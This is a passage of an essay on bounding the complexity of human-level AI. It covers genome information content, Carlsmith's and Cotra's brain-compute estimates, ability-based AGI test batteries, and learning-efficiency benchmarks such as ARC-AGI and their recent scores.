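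**A brain needs an environment to develop.** Novella said that the visual cortex needs something to see, depth perception needs two working eyes, movement needs gravity to work against, and language needs other speakers. He concluded that no brain is ever unaffected by its environment, so Kurzweil's limit doesn't apply to any real brain.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about 10<sup>9</sup> bits over a lifetime. Smith thought the true figure was ten times higher, which would be more information than the genome contains. The eyes alone take in something like 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in seventy years. The genome therefore gives no upper bound on the complexity of the trained system. But Chabris asked about the initial design of a machine that learns from experience, which doesn't include what the machine learns. The genome still gives an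 upper bound on that design, provided that the machine's surroundings are about as rich as a child's.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks because the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times. Novella replied that each repetition has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain, so "repeat a billion times" is not an adequate description. Both can be right. Specifying just one bit separately for each of a billion modules would take up about a sixth of the genome's 6.2 billion bits, so most of the individual differences must come from general rules, chance or experience.

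*Lost in translation*, a paper on how much brains differ between people, compares the genome's 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits with at least 10<sup>14</sup> bits for the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. It calls the difference an "information chasm" and infers that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. But a wiring diagram, like the chess tables, can be enormous when written out and still have a short description. Any random details in the wiring lengthen the description of a particular brain but aren't part of the design.

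**A short description may be very hard to find.** Smith estimated that between 10<sup>42</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup> organisms have lived on Earth, and evolution took a good part of that history to produce the human genome. Kurzweil expected engineers to do better by studying the brain. Novella doubted that progress would be as steady as Kurzweil thought. Reading the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as reading the first, whereas in speech recognition each further gain in accuracy was harder than the one before. The difficulty of the search doesn't affect the bound on description length, but it means that the genome's modest size is no reason to expect a small research programme.

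### Growing a network from a small genome

If a brain's wiring is far too large to be stored in the genome, the genome must contain rules for producing it. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, a colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth. The genome must therefore carry a compressed version of circuits that already work, as well as a good method of learning.

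Whether a genome could list every connection between neurons depends on the animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a full table of their connections has 302<sup>2</sup>, or about 91,000, entries. Its genome of 200 million bits could hold the table two thousand times over. The human cortex has about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the human genome can hold.

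Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works without training. They used a large artificial neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

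One task was to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The large network had about 600,000 parameters and reached 98% after ordinary training. A "genome" of about 2,000 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94% before it was trained on any digits. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome encoded the arrangement of the connections and not only their typical strengths.

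On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for the fully trained network. The compressed networks started ahead of randomly connected ones but didn't learn any faster from there. A network built from a genome for digits learned to recognise pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. But some of what the CIFAR-10 genomes had captured helped another network read house numbers.

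These results confirm that working circuits can have descriptions hundreds of times shorter than their wiring diagrams. They don't show that a genome can specify a human cortex, which would need a compression factor 300 to 3,000 times larger than 322. That factor is not an upper limit, since the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues also had to train the full network repeatedly to find their short genomes, so the short description did not avoid the computation needed for learning.

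How much a network's connections can be compressed also depends on the task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares networks that learned their connections directly with networks whose connections came from a small genome. The generated connections had a simpler structure and kept it as the researchers added harder versions of the task. In the directly trained networks, connections for a memory task were consistently harder to compress than those for judging whether a count is odd or even. Finding the smallest genome for an intelligent system therefore requires specifying what the system must be able to do from the start.

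### The computing power of a brain

Even a short design could need a computer too fast to build. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough.

Carlsmith gave most weight to counting what the brain's parts do. Roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the brain's synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second in total. Another method starts from a part of the brain that existing software can partly imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up. Carlsmith trusted this method less, because nobody was sure how complete the imitation was or how typical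 these parts are of the whole brain.

Physics provides a ceiling. By Landauer's principle (named after a different Landauer, the physicist Rolf), erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than the number of bits it erases. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

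He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He was estimating an upper bound, and the minimum could be much lower, since a better design might need only 10<sup>12</sup>.

Computers had already reached these speeds. In 2020 a graphics processor that could do about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second cost around $10,000, so ten of them would have matched Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> for about $100,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was about 400 times as fast as all ten together. Carlsmith assumed enough memory and the right software, and he said the software might be very hard to create. Creating it by machine learning takes much more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture and 10<sup>19</sup>,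 a billion times as many, to train.

### Cotra's anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures in a 2020 report on when people could afford to *train* a machine with transformative abilities. She had no direct way of knowing how much computation the training would take, so she used several biological comparisons, called "anchors". The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by 2023 the largest language models had used more than that in training. The largest anchor was the computation performed by all animal brains over evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

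The anchors in between assumed a neural network that needs about as much computing power as a brain. The computing power needed to train it depended on whether it had to learn from tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor assumed a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, projected how quickly computing would become cheaper and be used more efficiently, and arrived at a date in the early 2050s.

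Even the evolution anchor is not a strict upper bound, although evolution did produce people. It counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but omits the computation needed to simulate their environment, which a programmer repeating the process would also have to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, because everyone understands that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either of them uses it. He argued that the computation a machine needs falls as its builders learn more, and that an estimate from biology applies to only one method,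 which no engineer will follow.

This is a strong objection to using a biological figure as a best guess, and a reason to expect such guesses to be too high. It doesn't affect the upper bound on the computation needed to run a mind. If a brain works with the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, some program could do the same, even if many more efficient programs exist.

A comment by David Schneider-Joseph, which the blogger Scott Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, supports Yudkowsky's point. Cotra had assumed that artificial systems would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Schneider-Joseph noticed that she had based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have little to do with machine learning and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier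 or later.

### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that Cotra's forecast date in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late. She had been right that progress would come largely from more computation, and close on how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. Her least accurate input was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She had assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated it at 200%, a tripling each year.

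Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she expected a transformative system to be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear benchmark. Later research suggested instead that gains are slower on easy, well-studied tasks than on the hardest ones. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

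Together with smaller errors, this meant that "effective" computation, which counts both additional hardware and better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When the reviewer John Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

The growth rate affects the date much more than the anchors do. Alexander puts the gap between the computation available in 2020 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 21.6 years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11.7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. If the biological estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. A forecast can therefore be nearly right even with a poor estimate of how much computation intelligence takes. If AGI does arrive around 2030, the success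 of Crox's correction would thus be weak evidence that Cotra's anchors were sound.

Algorithmic progress also changes the quantity that the anchors were supposed to measure. If methods improve by 30% a year, an estimate of training computation that was correct for 2020 would be about five times too high by 2026, and if they improve threefold each year, it would be 729 times too high. An estimate of the FLOP needed to train an AGI therefore has to specify a year, much as a measurement of a program's length has to specify the programming language.

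Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find new approaches before the existing one produced AGI. Alexander gives him credit for the earlier date but thinks no such shift has happened. The main candidate is the practice, since 2024, of letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this change too small to explain the error in Cotra's forecast, but other readers thought it was what Yudkowsky had in mind.

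In 2022, Cotra moved her own median date to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March 2026, she wrote that forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative. Those forecasts were about the length of the software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year, which researchers can measure without knowing anything about brains.

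## Testing a list of human abilities

Another way to use people as the example is to record only what they can do, whereas a description of a genome or a brain also includes things that intelligence may not need. Researchers take the abilities that psychologists have found in people, test a machine on each one, and use the resulting profile in place of a definition. The tests identify machines that are as able as people, but they don't measure complexity, so someone then has to look up how large those machines are.

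### How psychologists found the abilities

The list often comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many test scores by a few underlying quantities. Suppose a thousand people take four tests. People with large vocabularies tend to know many facts (a correlation of 0.7), and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at imagining folded paper (0.6). The correlation between a test from the first pair and a test from the second is only 0.3. A psychologist would explain this pattern by two abilities, one verbal and one spatial.

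In a 1993 book, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 collections of such scores and arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze. The middle level contains a few broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. The top level is a single general factor, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Publishers have since revised most of the major IQ tests to fit the theory.

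Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. If all thousand people got full marks on a fifth test, its scores couldn't correlate with anything, and the analysis would find no ability behind them, however much skill the test required. A list made this way may leave out abilities that almost everyone has, and a machine might lack those.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a test of things that almost everyone can do. As Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Most other tests measure the hardest problems that models can solve in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that the leading models still get wrong.

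### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted ten domains from the theory, gave each 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower tasks. The test excludes physical skills and the sense of touch. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

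| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
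| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

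GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model could store anything new for later. Users often work around this by putting everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the text the model is working on. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

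The framework describes the tasks but has no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on the questions, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

The total of 57% is of little use for judging current systems. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores nobody can tell how close the 2026 models have come.

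### Adding up an uneven profile

A single total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and be unable to remember anything new. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable.

How much a weakness matters depends on the rule for combining the scores. Suppose one system scores 60 on each of four abilities, while another scores 100 on three of them and 4 on the last. The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which for the uneven system is

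(100 × 100 × 100 × 4)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 45.

The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the reciprocals, 4 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 14.

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 76 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 14 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 4 |

The uneven system wins under the first rule and loses under the other three. All four belong to one family,

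M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>,

where s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averaging M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, less than half its arithmetic mean. (Fourati used an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.)

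GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. A billionth would have given 8%, and a hundredth 39%, although no memory test could distinguish between the three replacements. The combined score of 24% depends much less on the replacement, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

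Fourati defends the stricter rules by arguing that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence for the stricter rules, because a model's percentage score on any test depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

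A stronger reason to hesitate is that a deaf person with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but a geometric mean of 0. Henry Molaison, the patient who could form no lasting memories of events, would also score badly. Both lack an ability that matters in daily life, but few people would say that either lacked intelligence.

Scores under the strict rules also depend on how finely one divides the list. Fourati recalculated the domain scores from their narrower parts, and GPT-5's score for reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, because the model had scored zero on working out hidden rules. Its visual score fell from 40% to about 1%. He concludes that the original domain scores are inflated. But almost anyone would fail at something on a long enough list of narrow abilities, so a strict rule would give most people a score near zero as well.

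Choosing p is a decision about what intelligence is. A high p lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while a low p makes every ability on the list nearly necessary. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't settle the choice, because it describes how abilities vary together in people, not how much of each one a mind must have.

### Placing machines among people

Google DeepMind's researchers took a different approach and did not calculate a total. In 2023 they proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can handle. It did not specify how to measure either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists ten faculties to test. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own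 thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

People and machines would take the same tests under the same conditions and with the same tools. The questions would be secret, and an independent party would check the results. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's result for each faculty would be the share of these people it outperforms. This is more informative than a raw score, since 70 correct answers out of 100 could be better or worse than nearly everyone's score.

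Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle with some real tasks. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. But far fewer than half of the people in that sample would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, one in eleven would be.

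Chabris asked for a machine with at least the abilities of a typical human being, but a typical person would probably fail this test. Most people would probably also fail Hendrycks and colleagues' version, where a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten domains and not merely a college degree. If a machine passed either test, its size would be a reasonable upper bound on the complexity needed for human-level intelligence. The size of the smallest machine that could pass would not be a lower bound, because a simpler machine might match a typical person, including that person's weaknesses.

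The DeepMind framework has produced few results so far. The profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues judged that existing tests were not good enough to profile real ones. In March 2026 DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

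The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is by one of the winners, who writes as zxsimon and entered the executive functions track with a partner and a set of simple games. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes halfway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

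In another game, the player must work out which creatures are strong against which others. Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking worse ones. By then the rules were about to reverse. Five people tried these battle games and found them trivial. This is useful evidence that the games are easy, although the five are far from a representative sample.

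In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never use the model alone and outsiders often can't separate it from the tools. They admit that the tools can keep a test from measuring what it is meant to. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, for example, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

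Suppose a developer adds a few hundred lines of code that let a language model keep a diary and read it the next morning. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can do, not how it does it, so they could credit the model with memory if it then remembered yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to call the diary a contortion, because they think real memory continually changes the system's own parameters. Closing the memory gap might therefore add very little to the initial design on the first view, but require a new learning method of unknown length on the second. Web searches make the size of the finished system similarly hard to estimate, because a machine that needs them to pass a test depends partly on billions of pages stored elsewhere.

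### A short program with an average IQ

The main objection to this approach is that a test can be valid for people and invalid for machines. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Asking people to add a number to a list and then reverse the list is a fair test of working memory, because they have to hold the list in mind while they change it. The Python expression `(x+[40])[::-1]` does the same task for a list of any length that fits in the computer's memory. The expression has only 14 characters, or 112 bits, and nobody would infer from its success that Python can follow an argument or plan a journey.

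In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, computer scientists at Monash University in Australia, wrote a Perl program of about 960 lines, with rules for common types of IQ test question, such as continuing a series of numbers. The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, on which the average person scores around 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests from books by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 108 on another. It scored 59, 60 and 84 on the remaining three, so its success depended heavily on the kind of question.

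At 40 characters per line, the average in Karpathy's chatbot code, the Perl program would be about 310,000 bits long. That is about a ninth of the length of Karpathy's code, and the Perl program needed no training. Sanghi and Dowe sensibly concluded that passing an IQ test doesn't make a machine intelligent. If an average IQ score were sufficient for intelligence, 310,000 bits plus the Perl interpreter would have been an upper bound on the complexity of an intelligent machine, and the question would have been settled in 2003.

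The test works for people because a person who can continue a number series can usually do many other things. Decades of research link people's test scores to their performance at work, but zxsimon notes that little such evidence exists for language models. zxsimon also doubts that any single prompt reveals a model's full ability, since the same model can do better or worse depending on how the question is asked. Both high and low scores may therefore misrepresent what a model can do.

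Defenders of ability tests reply that a broad set of tests is much harder to pass with special tricks. Sanghi and Dowe's program could not recognise a face, transcribe a lecture or recall last week's conversation, and all of these abilities count towards Hendrycks and colleagues' total. The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar point in 2011, after IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to assemble IQ tests that no programmer had seen, and said he would regard a program as intelligent only if it could solve them without its programmers' help.

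Breadth alone is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because someone with a trick for each of ten domains could put the ten programs in one file and add a few lines to choose between them. If each program were as long as Sanghi and Dowe's, the total would be about 3.1 million bits, only slightly more than Karpathy's code. The combined program would have no more general ability than the ten separate ones.

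For many of the tasks, though, nobody has found a short program that works well. Hand-written rules can continue a number series, but the programs that transcribe speech or recognise objects well are trained networks with millions or billions of parameters. A battery that includes these tasks excludes anything like the 960 lines of Perl, but not a large network trained on every type of question on the list. This is why Detterman's condition that the tests be new matters more than the number of tests.

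## Testing how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks

Detterman's condition suggests a test that needs no list of abilities. A tester can give a system an unfamiliar task, allow a little practice, and measure how well it does. Someone who plays a sensible game of chess an hour after first seeing a board has shown a talent for learning, whereas a grandmaster's opening moves mostly show years of study. A test of learning therefore has to control for what the system already knew. Some researchers do this by generating tasks at random so that nobody can have practised them, and others by hand-designing tasks that need very little knowledge.

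### An intelligence test for anything

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence averages an agent's success over all computable environments, but nobody can calculate it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a version that an examiner could run. They wanted it to work for any subject, including people, other animals, machines and extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner could stop at any moment and have a rough score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

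The anytime test draws its environments at random according to their complexity, which it measures with a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Very simple environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure. The anytime test gives complex environments more influence by adapting to the subject, much as some computer-based exams follow a right answer with a harder question, so subjects of very different ability soon face different problems.

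Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required the environments to be balanced, so that a subject acting at random can expect a score of zero. The environments must also respond quickly to the subject's actions, because a test can't run for a thousand moves just to show whether one action was wise. Hernández-Orallo designed a class of environments for such tests that also has no traps, meaning that no series of moves can leave the subject with good or bad rewards for ever. This excludes cases like Leike and Hutter's, where the first action decided almost the entire score.

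### Twenty people and a short program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to people and to a learning program. Each environment had three to nine squares connected by moves. Two figures, Good and Evil, walked around the squares, repeating the same pattern of moves. Good left positive rewards on the squares it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see the whole board but had to work out which figure was which and where each would go next.

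The subject made 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 across all seven. The researchers roughly estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the figures' pattern with ordinary software and measuring its compressed length. For example, one pattern of 26 symbols shrank to 19.

Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test. The researchers used neutral symbols for Good and Evil, since a skull and crossbones would have given people an unfair hint. The program was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation. After each move, it adjusts one entry:

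new value = old value + 0.05 × (reward + 0.35 × best next value − old value).

The "best next value" is the highest entry for the program's current situation. All entries start at 2, and rewards range from 0 to 2, with 1 as neutral. If a move earns a neutral reward, its entry falls to 2 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.35 × 2 − 2) = 1.985. The untried moves are still at 2, so they now rank slightly higher. The program has no concept of a pattern or of another creature.

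On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference could easily be due to chance, and neither did significantly better in environments of any size. Both scored lower when the patterns were more complex, so the scores did reflect difficulty to some extent.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treated the near-tie as evidence against the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a test on which it scored about as well as university researchers was failing to measure whatever separates the two. They admitted that the comparison favoured the program in some ways. They had tried 400 combinations of its two settings and kept one that worked well in such environments, but the people had no equivalent tuning. The program also started each environment with no memory of the previous one, which people could not do. With only twenty people and short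 exercises, the study could have missed a real difference, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that longer exercises might help Q-learning even more.

They thought the main fault was the choice of environments. Most randomly generated environments are very simple, and even the complicated ones contain little to interact with. Good and Evil never react to the subject, and what a person learns in one exercise helps little in the next. People are good at building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others, but the test didn't draw on either skill.

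To reach this verdict, the researchers had to assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. That is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to reject a thermometer that gives the same reading for ice and boiling water. But a rough ranking can only rule tests out, because a test that ranks people above Q-learning could still be wrong about two advanced machines.

An upper bound based on this test would be even more misleading than one based on IQ tests. Q-learning fits into about fifty lines of code. At forty characters per line, that is 16,000 bits, about a twentieth of the length of Sanghi and Dowe's program.

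### Skill for a given amount of practice

Generating tasks at random makes them unfamiliar but doesn't measure how much a system already knows. François Chollet included this quantity in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. In simplified form, his measure is

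intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games. One needed 30 practice games and the other 390. Let the difficulty be 0.5, let 100 games count as one unit of experience, and let both systems start with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge. The quick learner gets

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1,

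and the slow learner gets

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1.

If a programmer had given the quick learner some good strategies in advance, raising its prior knowledge to 0.7, its score would drop to 0.4.

Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to define difficulty as how far the task goes beyond the practice. Suppose the shortest program that plays the game well has 1,000 bits, and someone who already has the shortest program for the practice games needs another 300 bits to produce it. The difficulty is 0.3. If the practice already covers everything in the final test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for passing. Prior knowledge is defined similarly, as the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise.

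Only knowledge that helps with the task counts against a system, so the formula doesn't penalise size. A network with a trillion parameters and a program of a few thousand bits can get the same score, so we can't infer from the measure itself how complex an intelligent machine must be. Chollet's full formula also weights each task by how much the assessor values success at it. The definition therefore still depends on a judgement about which abilities matter, as Majumdar would expect.

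Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because it depends on shortest programs. Chollet therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, such as "fill in every closed shape", and then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to need only what nearly everybody learns in early childhood, such as what an object is and how to count. If all solvers start with this knowledge and see the same examples, the one with the highest score is the most efficient learner.

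The weak point is the condition that all solvers start with this knowledge. Chollet chose knowledge that people already have. A language model starts with far more, and its developers can also train it on similar puzzles.

### From coloured grids to games without rules

People found the first puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition built around these tests, two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set of tasks and together solved every task. AI systems made little progress for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

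OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so it had more relevant experience than a person seeing such a puzzle for the first time. The additional computing power raised its score by almost twelve points, but Chollet's formula has no term for computation, so a machine that runs for a week on three examples counts as equally efficient as one that runs for a second.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two members of the public solved each one, but that doesn't mean a typical person could solve them all. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about the test, the interviewee says that 400 people took it and averaged 66%. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

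The competition entries help estimate complexity because they run on fixed hardware without internet access, so they can't rely on pages or programs stored elsewhere. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It used an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits per parameter, the complete network would take up about 530 billion bits. This is a rough upper bound on the size needed for a trained system to beat the average person at these puzzles.

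Faisal mentions a far smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.2 billion bits, about a seventh the size of Karpathy's $100 chatbot. It still scored well above the 2025 winner, although the two were tested on different sets of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

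The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so it matches Chollet's idea more closely than a count of solved puzzles would. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

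As a group, people could complete all the games, but the typical player scores below 100% because some players fail to finish a level and many who finish need more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

At the launch, the best model scored 0.51%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and its GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

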